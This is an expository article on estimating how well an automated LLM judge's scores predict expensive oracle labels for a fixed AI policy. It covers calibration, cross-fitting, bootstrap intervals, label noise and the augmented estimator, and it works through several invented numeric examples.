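# Estimating how well an automated judge predicts outcomes under a fixed policy

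## What is estimated, and why is the policy held fixed?

An automated judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores the responses of another AI system, a practice called "LLM-as-a-judge". Developers use such judges because expert ratings are expensive and slow to collect, while a judge can rate every response at little cost. Developers want to know how good the responses are by a better standard than the judge's score, such as an expert's opinion or whether the user's problem went away, but they can afford to apply that standard to only a few responses. The statistical problem is to estimate from those few how the scores relate to the better standard, and to give an accurate margin of error for the result.

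Medical statisticians have worked for decades on a similar problem with surrogate endpoints, which are quick measurements, such as blood pressure, used in place of outcomes that take longer to observe, such as strokes. For language models, one of the fullest treatments is *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, December 2025, revised January 2026), which combines a method, a software library and a large benchmark.

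### Five thousand responses and 250 labels

In a hypothetical example, a team runs a chat assistant and has saved 5,000 of its responses, each to a different prompt. A judge model has scored all of them, but the team can afford only 250 expert ratings. The team wants to know how good the assistant's responses are on average, and how much the judge's scores help in estimating that.

It could report the average of the judge's 5,000 scores, or ignore the judge and average the 250 expert ratings. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the expert ratings alone give a noisy estimate because there are few of them, while the judge's scores alone give a biased one because language models' scores tend to be similar and to avoid the ends of the scale. The obvious remedy is to use both sets. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation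 with LLM Judges*, describes this as changing the judge's role from replacing human raters to assisting them.

The system being evaluated is called the *policy*, written π. It consists of a particular model, system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives the model) and settings. Changing any of these produces a different policy. Most systems generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different responses. Formally, a policy is therefore a probability distribution over responses for each prompt.

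The *judge score*, S, is the number or verdict the judge gives every response. The *oracle label*, Y, is the expensive measurement that the team has decided to treat as the truth. The oracle can be a panel of doctors, a customer's decision to renew, or a larger language model, and it can be wrong. The *welfare outcome*, Y\*, is the benefit to people that the label should reflect but may miss. Labels alone cannot show that Y and Y\* agree, however many the team collects.

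Of the n = 5,000 responses with a judge score, the m = 250 that also have an oracle label form the *labelled sample*. The team uses those 250 pairs of scores and labels to fit a *calibration function*, f, which turns a judge score into a predicted oracle label. If responses with a score of 0.85 have an average label of 0.75, then f(0.85) = 0.75. The *residual* is the oracle label minus the predicted one, Y − f(S), and it is negative when the prediction is too high.

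### Random samples and margins of error

The 250 responses should be chosen at random, with every response having the same chance of selection. Unequal chances also work if the team knows them and weights the labels to match. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), a paper on checking model outputs by hand, warns that an auditor who mostly checks the outputs a model was unsure of can see too few of its confident mistakes. Relying on ratings that users volunteer is no safer, because annoyed users may volunteer more often than contented ones.

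If the team repeatedly drew a fresh set of 250 responses, labelled them and averaged the labels, the averages would differ a little from draw to draw, even if every draw were fair. The *standard error* is the standard deviation of those averages, which is their typical distance from the true value when the method has no bias. For a plain average, it equals the standard deviation of the individual labels divided by the square root of their number. If the assistant's labels run from 0 to 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error with 250 labels is 0.25/√250, or about 0.016.

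A *confidence interval* turns this into a range. The usual 95 per cent interval for an average extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, here about 0.031. If the 250 labels averaged 0.70, the interval would run from 0.67 to 0.73. The 95 per cent is how often intervals computed this way should contain the true value over repeated samples. The team can't tell whether any one interval does. *Coverage* is how often the intervals actually contain the true value over those samples, and it can fall far below 95 per cent when the formula leaves out a source of error. The *naive interval* treats judge scores as if they were oracle labels, so it leaves out the judge's bias. With 5,000 scores it is very narrow, and it is centred on the judge's average even if that average is biased.

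Labeling all 5,000 responses would shrink the margin from 0.031 to about 0.007. It would not reach zero, because the team cares about all the prompts its users send, and the 5,000 responses come from only a sample of them. The better the judge's scores predict the labels, the further they can move the margin from 0.031 towards 0.007.

### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

The same 250 labels can serve to estimate three different things. *Strength of prediction* is how closely the predicted labels follow the actual ones from response to response. Its measure is the explained variance,

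R² = 1 − Var(Y − f(S)) / Var(Y),

the share of the variance of oracle labels that the calibrated score accounts for. (Variance, Var, is the standard deviation squared.) R² equals 1 when the residual never varies, and 0 when subtracting the prediction leaves as much variation as there was before.

The *mean residual*, E[Y − f(S)], is the average error of the predictions, with E standing for the average over everything the policy would write for the prompts it receives. The *mean outcome*, V(π) = E[Y], is the average oracle label under the policy, which is what the team set out to learn. A line of algebra connects it to the mean residual, whatever function f may be:

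V(π) = E[f(S)] + E[Y − f(S)].

The mean outcome is the mean prediction plus the mean residual. R² does not appear in the equation at all, and so a judge can predict superbly and still give the wrong mean. Four invented responses are enough to see it:

| Response | Oracle label | Predicted label | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
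| D | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.2 |

The predictions rank the responses correctly and get every gap between them right. The residual is the same for every response, so R² is 1, but the predicted mean is 0.7 and the true mean is 0.5. Scoring a million more responses of the same kind would only narrow the interval around 0.7. A rule that predicts 0.5 for every response has an R² of 0, but its mean residual is also 0, so its predicted mean is exactly right.

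To compute R², much statistical software divides the mean *squared* residual by the variance of the labels, whereas the definition above divides the variance of the residual by it. Average error therefore lowers the software's R², which is 0.2 for the four responses. The two versions agree when the average error is zero, so the difference matters mainly for raw, uncalibrated scores.

Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, reanalysed 480 labelled responses from a public sample released with *Causal Judge Evaluation*. Raw judge scores and oracle labels had a correlation of 0.39, so the best straight-line calibration would account for 0.15 (0.39 squared) of the variance in those 480 labels. The judge's mean was 0.840 and the oracle's was 0.754, so the raw scores were too high by 0.086 on average. Sood's figures imply a standard error of about 0.01 for that gap, so sampling error is unlikely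 to explain it. Sood reports an R² of −0.026, by the software's formula, when the raw score itself is used as the prediction. The scores still carry information despite the negative R², which is due in good part to a scale that runs too high and needs recalibrating.

Kim objects to the opposite habit, in which a developer reports how well the judge agrees with human raters and uses that agreement to justify dropping them. Such agreement is evidence about the strength of prediction, but it may be very weak evidence about the mean. An interval for one of the three quantities is never an interval for another. A team that knows R² lies between 0.35 and 0.45 knows roughly how useful its judge is, but not whether its assistant's mean score is 0.5 or 0.7.

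Suppose R² is 0.4 for the invented assistant. The variance of its labels is 0.25², or 0.0625. The calibrated score accounts for 0.025 of this, leaving a residual variance of 0.0375 and a residual standard deviation of about 0.19. This case is more favorable than Sood's sample, though a curved calibration function might raise that sample's 0.15 somewhat.

### What a fixed policy secures

All of these averages presuppose a single population to average over. One draw from it consists of a prompt x, a response a, a score s and a label y, and the probability of the draw factors into

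p(x) · π(a | x) · p(s, y | x, a).

The first factor depends on what users ask, the second is the policy, and the third depends on the judge and the oracle, which together determine how likely a given response is to receive particular scores and labels. While all three stay fixed, prompts, responses, scores and labels have one *joint distribution*, and labelling a random 250 of the 5,000 responses gives 250 complete draws from it. The labelled responses then differ from the unlabelled ones only by chance. If the labelled responses with a score of 0.85 have an average label of 0.75, then 0.75 is also a fair estimate for the unlabelled responses with that score. The team can therefore apply f, estimated from the 250, to all 5,000 without knowing how the judge works or why it errs.

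*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) sets up the simplest version of this problem. A judge and an oracle each mark responses from one fixed target model as failures or not. A small sample has both marks, and a much larger one has only the judge's. Three numbers then fully describe the joint distribution of the two marks: the model's failure rate, the share of real failures that the judge catches, and the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly flags. Both samples must come from the same distribution, and keeping the target model fixed is a large part of what makes that assumption reasonable.

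Changing the policy changes the second factor, even if users send the same prompts. A new system prompt might make the assistant wordier, and if the judge overrates long answers, a score of 0.85 will no longer correspond to the same average label. A calibration function fitted on one policy may therefore fail on another. Some policy changes are easy to miss. If the team starts generating four responses per prompt and showing users the one with the highest judge score, it is running a new policy, even though the underlying model is the same.

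Holding the policy fixed is not quite enough, because the judge and the users' requests can also change. The provider may update the judge model, the scoring instructions may change, or users may ask different things in December than in June. "Fixed policy" is therefore shorthand for keeping the policy, the judge, and the mix of requests the same while the team collects its scores and labels.

### Why the methods are called causal

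The word "causal" in the title of Landesberg and Narayan's paper refers to asking what the mean outcome would be *if* policy π wrote the responses. For any prompt, we can imagine the label that each possible policy's response would earn. Statisticians call these labels potential outcomes and write Y(π) for the one under π. The mean outcome is its average, V(π) = E[Y(π)]. Nearly all potential outcomes are missing, because nobody ran most of the policies or labelled most of the responses. Causal inference is largely the study of when observed outcomes can be used to fill in the missing ones.

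How hard that is depends on what is missing. The invented team can run its own assistant, so it has a response and a score for every prompt and lacks only labels. It also knows why they are missing, because it ran the lottery that decided which responses to label. Kim describes the same arrangement as a two-stage sampling design, in which everything gets a judge rating at the first stage and a subsample gets human ratings at the second, with the chance of receiving a human rating known by design. This design removes the usual worry in causal work that whatever decided which outcomes went missing was also related to the outcomes.

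The problem is harder when a developer has only old logs of one policy's responses and wants to estimate the mean outcome under another policy without generating new responses. The standard approach, *off-policy evaluation*, weights each logged response by how much more or less likely the new policy would have been to write it than the old one. *Causal Judge Evaluation* covers both situations and recommends fresh responses from the policy in question wherever a developer can get them. In both situations, the judge's score has to predict the outcome but doesn't have to cause it.

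### The Arena benchmark

Checking whether an interval has the right coverage requires the true value, which is normally unknown. Landesberg and Narayan therefore labelled everything, then withheld most of the labels from their methods. They started with 5,000 opening prompts chosen at random from English conversations on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people chat with anonymous models. They dropped 39 because of technical failures when computing how likely each model was to produce a given text, which left 4,961.

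Five policies answered every prompt. The reference policy, *base*, was Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, instructed to be a helpful assistant. *Clone* was the same model and instruction with a different random seed, and *premium* was the larger Llama 3.1 405B. *Parallel universe prompt* used the 70B model with an instruction to imagine many versions of its reply and choose the one that would most improve the user's life. The fifth policy, *unhelpful*, was instructed to confuse and mislead the user. The researchers included it because they expected a calibration learned from ordinary responses to fail on it.

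The judge was OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1-nano, and the oracle was its much larger GPT-5, which costs roughly 16 times as much. Both were instructed to score responses from 0 to 100 based on relevance, helpfulness, clarity and completeness, and the researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. GPT-5 scored each response once, with some randomness in its output, so the scores the benchmark treats as true are a little noisy. The benchmark can show how well a set of methods recovers GPT-5's average score from GPT-4.1-nano's scores and a few of GPT-5's own. Because GPT-5 is also a language model, the benchmark doesn't show whether human ratings would be as predictable.

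The researchers then revealed 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 per cent of the labels, at five sample sizes from 500 prompts up to the full set. They repeated every combination with 50 random seeds for each of 13 estimation methods, which made 16,250 runs. The lowest fraction at the full size is about 250 labels, close to the invented team's budget. Fifty repetitions are rather few for measuring coverage. If a method's true coverage were 95 per cent, the measured figure would vary by about three percentage points by chance, so small differences between single combinations mean little. The researchers left the unhelpful policy out of their figures for accuracy and coverage, but included it when they tested whether a method ranked the policies in the right order.

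## How well does the judge predict the outcome, and how certain is that figure?

The invented team only assumed an R² of 0.4. To get a real figure, it has to fit a calibration function to its 250 labelled responses, measure how closely the predictions follow the labels, and calculate a margin of error. R² depends on the calibration function as well as the judge. If equal steps in the judge's score correspond to very unequal steps in quality, a straight line can give a low R² where a curve would give a fairly high one.

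### Fitting the calibration function

The ideal calibration function is the average label at each score,

f(s) = E[Y | S = s],

where the vertical bar means "among responses with". No other function of the score has a smaller mean squared error. Its residuals average zero at every score, and therefore overall, and R² becomes simply Var(f(S)) / Var(Y).

The team has to assume something about the function's shape, because 250 labels on a scale from 0 to 100 come to only two or three per possible score, too few to give a reliable average at each one. In the simpler of their two versions, Landesberg and Narayan assume only that the predicted label never falls as the score rises. *Isotonic regression* finds the function with the smallest sum of squared residuals among all those that never fall.

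The calculation is easy to do by hand. Suppose six responses have scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and labels of 0.3, 0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9. Reading from the lowest score upwards, 0.3 and then 0.5 are in order. The third label, 0.4, is lower than the second, so the procedure pools the two neighbours and gives both their average, 0.45. That is still above 0.3, so nothing further back has to change. (If the average had fallen below 0.3, the first response would have joined the pool too.) The fourth label, 0.6, is in order, but the fifth, 0.5, is too low, and those two pool to 0.55. The last label stays at 0.9. The fitted values are

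0.3, 0.45, 0.45, 0.55, 0.55, 0.9.

The labels and the fitted values both add up to 3.2, because replacing two numbers with their average doesn't change their sum. Both means are therefore 0.533. On the labels used for fitting, the calibrated scores always have the same mean as the labels, which is partly why Landesberg and Narayan chose isotonic regression. Pooling also prevents the predictions from being more spread out than the labels.

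The fitted function is a step function that stays constant below the lowest labelled score and above the highest, because there are no labels there to fit. With a fixed policy and a random labelled sample, this hardly matters because few new responses score outside the labelled range. If no two scores are tied, the expected share that do is 2/(m + 1) for m labelled responses, or 0.8 per cent for 250.

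### Adding response length

LLM judges often favour longer responses whether or not they are better. A function of the score alone can't distinguish a short response that deserves its 0.85 from one that scored 0.85 because it was padded. Landesberg and Narayan therefore recommend a second, two-stage version that also uses response length.

The first stage predicts the label from the score and the length together, using splines (smooth curves joined end to end) with a penalty that discourages extreme fits. This gives each response a single number, called the index. The second stage replaces each index value with its rank among the labelled responses and runs isotonic regression of the labels on those ranks. Because the isotonic regression corrects any remaining distortion in the index and restores the right mean, the first stage can use almost any prediction method and can include other features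 of the prompt or response.

Length can improve the prediction even if it doesn't predict the labels by itself. Suppose the team's scores have a correlation of 0.63 with the labels and 0.5 with length, while length has no correlation with the labels. A straight-line fit on the score alone has an R² of 0.63², or 0.40. A linear fit on both score and length has an R² of 0.63²/(1 − 0.5²), or 0.53. The second fit can subtract the part of the score that the judge gave for length, and the remainder correlates more strongly with the labels.

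On the Arena benchmark, adding length raised the share of policy pairs that Landesberg and Narayan's recommended method put in the right order from 91.8 to 94.4 per cent, averaged over all sample sizes and label fractions. But the typical error in a policy's estimated mean rose slightly, from 0.022 to 0.026. They write that length improves ranking across all methods, but in their own results the methods that reweight old logs ranked slightly worse with it. These figures don't measure how much length added to R², because they describe errors in policy means rather than in predictions for single responses.

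A simpler check is the *partial correlation*, which is the correlation between score and label after subtracting the part of each that a linear fit on length predicts. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), which compares locally run LLM judges with human ratings, reports it for every judge, with a confidence interval on its difference from the ordinary correlation. The paper treats it as a robustness check and draws no causal conclusion, which seems right because controlling for length can raise or lower the correlation. In the example above, it raises the correlation from 0.63 to 0.73. If the experts' labels also had a correlation of 0.5 with length, it would lower the correlation to 0.51. Part of the agreement would then come from a shared preference for long answers, and the calculation can't show whether the experts are right to prefer them.

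### When higher scores go with worse responses

Isotonic regression fits badly when the average label really falls as the score rises over part of the scale. Suppose a judge gives scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 equally often, and the average labels at those scores are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, because many of the top-scoring responses are flattering and empty. Isotonic regression pools the upper two and predicts 0.5, 0.65 and 0.65. The mean prediction is still correct at 0.6, but the predictions have only a quarter of the variance of the true averages, so R² is a quarter of the highest value achievable from the judge's scores. If the average label fell steadily over the whole scale, isotonic regression would predict the same value for every score and R² would be zero, even though the scores carried plenty of information about the labels.

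Landesberg and Narayan chose the monotone shape because it keeps the fit stable, and they don't claim that it has to be true. This is a reasonable tradeoff with a few hundred labels, since most apparent dips in a small sample are noise. The two-stage version relaxes the constraint by first computing an index that can rise and then fall with the score, so that only the relation between the index and the label has to be monotone. They suggest comparing the two versions' prediction error on labels used to fit neither, and a team should check that comparison before attributing a low R² to the judge.

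### Five measures of predictive strength

| Measure | Calculation | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, r | Pearson correlation of raw scores and labels | How closely the labels follow a straight line in the score |
| Rank correlation, ρ | The same, after replacing scores and labels with their ranks | How consistently higher-scored responses have higher labels, on whatever scale |
| Explained variance, R² | 1 − Var(Y − f(S)) / Var(Y) | The share of the variance of labels that the calibrated score accounts for |
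| Residual standard deviation | Standard deviation of Y − f(S) | The typical spread of labels around their predictions, in the labels' own units |
| Binned calibration error | Average gap between mean prediction and mean label, over groups of responses with similar scores | How far off the predictions are on average at each level of the score |

If f is a straight line, R² equals r². The ideal f has an R² at least that large, and the difference is the share of the outcome's variance that the ideal f explains but a straight line doesn't.

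A team that wants the judge to pick the better of several drafts needs a high rank correlation and can ignore the scale. An R² of 0.4 is useful over thousands of responses but close to useless for deciding about one of them, so a team acting on a single score also needs the residual standard deviation. For the invented assistant, this is about 0.19. If the predicted label is 0.7, the actual one could easily be 0.4 or 0.95.

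The calibration error measures something that the first three measures leave out, but it is close to zero even for a rule that always predicts the overall mean. Small samples also inflate it. With 250 labeled responses in ten groups of 25 and a residual standard deviation of 0.19, a perfectly calibrated judge would still show a calibration error of about 0.03 by chance, so an error of that size is not evidence of miscalibration.

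Plotting the groups is more informative than averaging their gaps. Landesberg and Narayan recommend a reliability diagram, which plots each group's mean prediction against its mean label. If calibration is good, the points lie along the diagonal. They specify binomial intervals for the points, which suit labels that are either 0 or 1 but are too wide for graded labels. In a group of 25 with a mean label of 0.7, the binomial margin is about 0.18, while the actual spread of the invented assistant's labels around their predictions would give about 0.08. Intervals that are too wide by this much will often cover the diagonal even when the calibration is off.

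### Testing on labels the function has not seen

For the six responses above, the residuals from the isotonic fit are 0, 0.05, −0.05, 0.05, −0.05 and 0. Their squares sum to 0.01, and the squared deviations of the labels from their mean sum to 0.213, so R² is 1 − 0.01/0.213, or about 0.95. This high value is weak evidence that the judge predicts well, because the function was fitted to the same six labels and pooling only had to smooth over two small reversals.

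*Cross-fitting* removes this advantage by predicting each label with a function fitted without it. With six responses, the simplest way is to leave out one response at a time, fit the function to the other five, and predict the label of the one left out. When that response's score falls between two others, its prediction below lies on a straight line between their fitted values.

| Score | Label | Fitted to all six | Predicted from the other five |
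|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

The residual standard deviation rises from 0.04 to 0.22, which is more than the standard deviation of the labels (0.19), and R² drops from 0.95 to −0.34. Predicting each label with the average of the other five would give an R² of −0.44, so the scores did help a little despite the negative R², but six labels are far too few to show how much.

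The inflation shrinks quickly with more labels. If the labels were normally distributed noise with no relation to the scores, the isotonic fit would still have an average R² of

(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m) / (m − 1)

on the m labels used to fit it. That is 0.29 for six labels, 0.07 for 50 and 0.02 for 250. A judge with some real signal produces a staircase with more steps, so the inflation at 250 labels can be somewhat larger than 0.02, though still small beside the sampling error. With 50 labels, or with a first stage that has many features to choose from, it is a serious problem.

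Landesberg and Narayan use five groups, or folds, assigned by prompt so that two responses to the same prompt always fall in the same fold. The invented team would fit the function to 200 labels, predict the other 50, and repeat until every label had a prediction from a function that was not fitted to it. The resulting R² slightly understates how well the final function predicts, because the team fits that function to all 250 labels rather than 200. The R² can also be too high if the team tries several calibration methods and reports the best cross-fitted figure, since the best figure will partly reflect luck. This effect is slight with only two methods.

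### An interval for the correlation

A cross-fitted figure still needs a margin of error. For a correlation, there is a quick approximation due to the statistician Ronald Fisher. It converts r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)),

whose standard error is about 1/√(m − 3) whatever the true correlation. The team adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors and converts the two ends back.

An R² of 0.4 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.63, for which Fisher's z is 0.74. With 250 labels, the standard error of z is 0.064, so its 95% interval is 0.62 to 0.87, which corresponds to a correlation between 0.55 and 0.70. With 50 labels, the interval for the correlation is 0.43 to 0.77. Squaring these limits gives intervals for the variance explained by a straight-line calibration, which are 0.30 to 0.49 with 250 labels and 0.18 to 0.60 with 50. A team with 50 labels can therefore conclude little more than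 that its judge has some predictive value. Narrowing the interval for R² to 0.35–0.45 would take almost 900 labels.

Fisher's approximation assumes that the score-label pairs are independent and that scores and labels are jointly normal. Judge scores tend to bunch near the top of the scale, with a few very low ones that can dominate the correlation, and the interval can then be too narrow. The pairs are not independent if the labelled sample contains several responses to the same prompt. The formula also doesn't account for fitting, so it suits the correlation of labels with raw scores, not with predictions from a function fitted to the same labels.

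### The bootstrap

The bootstrap does not assume a normal distribution and works for any of the five measures. The team draws 250 responses with replacement from its labelled sample, refits the calibration function f to them, and recalculates the measure. It repeats this a few thousand times, and the middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval. The team refits f each time because f would also vary from sample to sample, and the interval should include that variation.

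Landesberg and Narayan's bootstrap draws whole prompts rather than single responses and refits the calibration function 2,000 times, redrawing any sample with fewer than 30 labels. They use it for the mean outcome, but it also gives an interval for R² if the team calculates a cross-fitted R² in every round. A resample of 250 responses contains only about 158 different ones, and the rest are copies. If copies of the same response are in both the fitting and testing folds, the function is tested on a response it was fitted to, and R² comes out too high. Assigning folds by prompt before drawing the copies prevents this.

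Functions fitted to 158 different responses predict a little worse than functions fitted to 250, so the bootstrap values of R² centre slightly below the original estimate. One remedy is to use their standard deviation as a standard error and centre the interval on the original estimate. This interval still has little theoretical support. An isotonic fit changes abruptly as responses enter and leave the sample, and Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge that this complicates formal guarantees for one of their variance methods. Their simulations tested intervals for policy means, and good coverage for those is weak evidence of good coverage for R². A team can compare its bootstrap interval with Fisher's and look for the reason if they differ by much.

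### What Causal Judge Evaluation reports

Landesberg and Narayan report neither R² nor an interval for it, and they don't report a correlation between GPT-4.1-nano's scores and GPT-5's. Their reporting checklist for users includes a reliability diagram and the root-mean-square error of cross-fitted predictions, overall and for the low, middle and high thirds of the data, but they give neither for the Arena benchmark. Their accuracy figures all concern the means and rankings of policies. For example, they report that calibration reduced the error in a policy's mean by 72 per cent, which doesn't measure how well the judge predicted single responses.

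The nearest substitute is the correlation of 0.39 in the 480 labelled responses from the public Arena sample. If those responses are independent, Fisher's approximation gives an interval from 0.31 to 0.46, so a straight-line calibration would explain 10 to 21 per cent of the variance. Even the top of that range is about half the share explained in the invented team's case. *Causal Judge Evaluation* reports good results for policy means, which evidently didn't require a judge that predicts single responses well.

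### Published intervals for agreement with people

Papers from 2026 increasingly report intervals for agreement between LLM judges and human raters, usually computed with the bootstrap. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* reports them for the correlation, the mean absolute error and the signed bias, each from 5,000 resamples. This is good practice because it gives separate intervals for the strength of prediction and the average error.

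*A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) compares large audio language models (LALMs) that judge recordings with three human raters on eight dimensions. Scores from one conversation are not independent, so the researchers resampled whole sessions, keeping each session's eight scores together. They then compared the judge's rank correlation with the human raters to the raters' average correlation with one another. For audio clarity, the humans' correlation was 0.47 (interval 0.34 to 0.58), while the judge's interval was 0.00 to 0.30. On the other seven dimensions the two intervals overlapped, which the researchers interpret as parity between the judge and a fourth human rater.

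Overlap between the judge's interval and the humans' interval is weak evidence of parity. Two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the correlations is clearly not zero, and wide intervals overlap almost regardless of that difference. For the handling of accents and dialects, the humans' correlation with one another was 0.08 (interval −0.01 to 0.29). The judge's interval, −0.12 to 0.17, overlaps this one, but the human raters agreed so little that there was hardly any agreement for the judge to match. A better method is to calculate the difference between the two correlations in every resample and report the interval for that difference.

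*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compares agreement within a panel of LLM judges and a panel of human examiners marking Thai bar-exam essays, using a coefficient that equals 1 for perfect agreement. The LLM panel agreed more, with a bootstrap interval for the difference of 0.03 to 0.76. The interval is wide because there were only 15 items to resample. The paper describes the direction of the difference as robust, since it was positive in 98.5 per cent of resamples. But nearly all of the difference came from three contested items, all from one question. Without them, the coefficients were 0.79 for the LLMs and 0.73 for the examiners. Agreement within a panel also doesn't show how well it predicts an outcome, because judges with the same bias will agree with one another.

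For judges that give verdicts instead of scores, the usual figure is the percentage of verdicts that an expert endorses. *When Cases Get Rare* (2026), a benchmark of clinical questions that fall outside standard guidelines, puts expert agreement with its judge between 85.6 and 96.9 per cent. This range is a Wilson interval, a standard method that remains reliable for proportions near 100 per cent, and its width implies that the experts checked somewhat fewer than a hundred verdicts. The researchers note that agreement was higher than the roughly 80 per cent reported for MT-Bench, a popular test of chat models, but the tasks are too different for the rates to be comparable. A judge that approves every answer will agree with the experts 90 per cent of the time if 90 per cent of the answers are good.

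### Noise in the labels

All these measures compare the judge with labels that contain errors of their own. An expert who rated the same response twice might give it 0.7 one day and 0.8 the next. Suppose the label is the sum of a true value T, meaning the average the expert would give over many repeated ratings, and random noise that has nothing to do with either T or the judge's score. The noise doesn't change how the label varies together with the score, but it does add to the label's total variance, so the correlation shrinks:

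r(S, Y) = r(S, T) × √reliability,

where the *reliability* of the labels is Var(T)/Var(Y), the share of their variance that isn't noise. Statisticians call the shrinkage attenuation.

If the noise in the invented team's labels has a standard deviation of 0.1, it contributes 0.01 of their variance of 0.0625, so the reliability is 0.84 and its square root is 0.917. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.63 by 0.917 gives a correlation of 0.69 with the true values, and dividing the observed R² of 0.40 by 0.84 gives 0.48. With labels this noisy, even a perfect judge would have a measured R² of only 0.84.

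The team can estimate the reliability by having some responses rated twice, independently, and correlating the two sets of ratings. This estimate has its own sampling error: a correlation of 0.84 between 50 pairs of ratings has an interval from 0.73 to 0.91, which would put the corrected correlation anywhere from 0.66 to 0.74 even if the 0.63 were exact. The correction also widens the original interval, from 0.55 to 0.70 before correction to 0.60 to 0.76 after it, with the reliability held at 0.84.

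Whether to correct for noise in the experts' labels depends on what the figure is for. The corrected correlation describes how well the judge follows the quality that the experts are trying to rate. But the team will use the noisy labels, so the uncorrected R² determines how much the judge's scores can improve the estimate of the mean outcome. Purely random label noise makes the calibration function less precise but doesn't bias it, because the noise averages out at every score. Randomness in the judge's scores needs no correction if the team will keep using single scores, because it affects how well those scores predict the outcome.

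GPT-5 scored each response in the Arena benchmark only once, so the reliability of its labels can't be calculated and the size of the noise is unknown. It ran at a temperature (a setting for randomness) of 1 because 0 wasn't available. Attenuation must lower the measured correlation between the two models somewhat, but shared mistakes could raise it, since both models come from the same developer and were given the same instructions. The formula doesn't account for shared mistakes, because it assumes that errors in the labels are unrelated to the judge's. Scoring a few hundred responses a second time would show the size of the random noise, but not the shared mistakes.

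Attenuation also distorts a popular comparison between judges and people. An average of many ratings is far less noisy than a single rating, so anyone's correlation with it will be higher. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) compares an LLM judge's ratings with the average of 16 human experts. The judge's correlation with that average was well above the typical correlation between two experts, and the paper concludes that the judge follows the collective opinion more consistently than one expert follows another. That may be true, but a judge that only matched an ordinary expert would also show a gap like this. Suppose any two experts have a correlation of 0.5. The average of 16 then has a reliability of 0.94, by a standard formula for averaged ratings, and one additional expert would have a correlation of √(0.5 × 0.94), or 0.69, with it. The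 fair comparison is between the judge's correlation with the panel average and each expert's correlation with the average of the others.

### A narrow range of quality

Correlation and R² also depend on how much the responses differ in quality. For the invented assistant, the calibrated score explains 0.025 of the labels' variance and leaves 0.0375 unexplained. If the assistant's responses were more uniform, so that the explained variance halved to 0.0125 while the residual variance stayed the same, R² would fall from 0.4 to 0.25 (0.0125/0.05) and the correlation from 0.63 to 0.5. The judge's errors would be the same size as before, with a residual standard deviation of 0.19, but there would be less variation to predict.

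*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* reports that there was little variance for a rank comparison where both the judge and the experts gave almost every response close to the top mark. Most of the judge's scores were within one point of the experts' average on the five-point scale, but a judge can achieve that without distinguishing between responses when nearly all of them deserve a 5.

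By contrast, mixing policies raises the correlation. Suppose the team adds an equal number of responses from a much weaker assistant, with a mean label 0.3 lower, and the same calibration function predicts that gap correctly. The gap adds 0.15², or 0.0225, to the explained variance. R² rises to 0.0475/0.085, or 0.56, and the correlation to 0.75, although the judge is no better at distinguishing between the original assistant's responses. Published correlations often come from many models of very different quality. A team evaluating one fixed policy should expect a lower figure from the same judge, and should measure it on that policy's own responses.

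## How do a few labels and many scores give a policy's mean outcome?

The invented team can estimate the mean outcome, V(π), from its 250 labels alone with a standard error of 0.0158. Adding the 5,000 judge scores can lower that standard error if the team uses the labels twice, once to fit the calibration function and once to measure that function's average error.

### Errors that more scores cannot fix

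The average raw score estimates how highly the judge rates the assistant, not how highly experts rate it. In the Arena sample that Sood reanalysed, 61 per cent of the judge's scores were exactly 0.85, and 86 per cent were 0.85 or higher. Only 48 per cent of the oracle's labels were 0.85 or higher.

Calibration corrects most of this distortion, but the average calibrated score is right only if the mean residual is zero. The mean residual may well differ from zero if the team fitted f to last quarter's responses or borrowed it from another project. Isotonic regression on the team's own labels is safer, but its predictions are guaranteed to match the mean only for the labels used for fitting. The function partly fits noise in those 250 labels, so its predictions for the policy's other responses can still be slightly off on average.

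Collecting more scores doesn't reduce this error. With an R² of 0.4 and a fixed f, the mean of 5,000 predictions has a standard error of about 0.002, so a mean residual of 0.02 makes the estimate wrong by nine standard errors.

### The augmented estimator

The remedy is to estimate the mean residual from the labelled sample and add it to the mean prediction:

θ̂ = (1/n) Σ f(Sᵢ) + (1/m) Σ [Yᵢ − f⁽⁻ⁱ⁾(Sᵢ)].

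The first sum runs over all n responses and the second over the m labelled ones. The team fits f⁽⁻ⁱ⁾, the cross-fitted version of f, without response i or anything else in its fold. The formula is the augmented estimator that Landesberg and Narayan recommend when a developer can generate fresh responses. If the team's mean prediction is 0.712 and its mean cross-fitted residual is −0.009, the estimate is 0.703.

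The four responses in the first section are an extreme case because their predictions were all 0.2 too high. Labelling any one of them reveals a residual of −0.2, and adding this to the predicted mean of 0.7 gives the true mean of 0.5.

Cross-fitting is essential here because, after an isotonic fit, the residuals on the labels used for fitting average exactly zero. A correction computed from them would therefore be zero even if the function were biased. For the six responses in the previous section, the residuals from leaving out one response at a time average 0.007.

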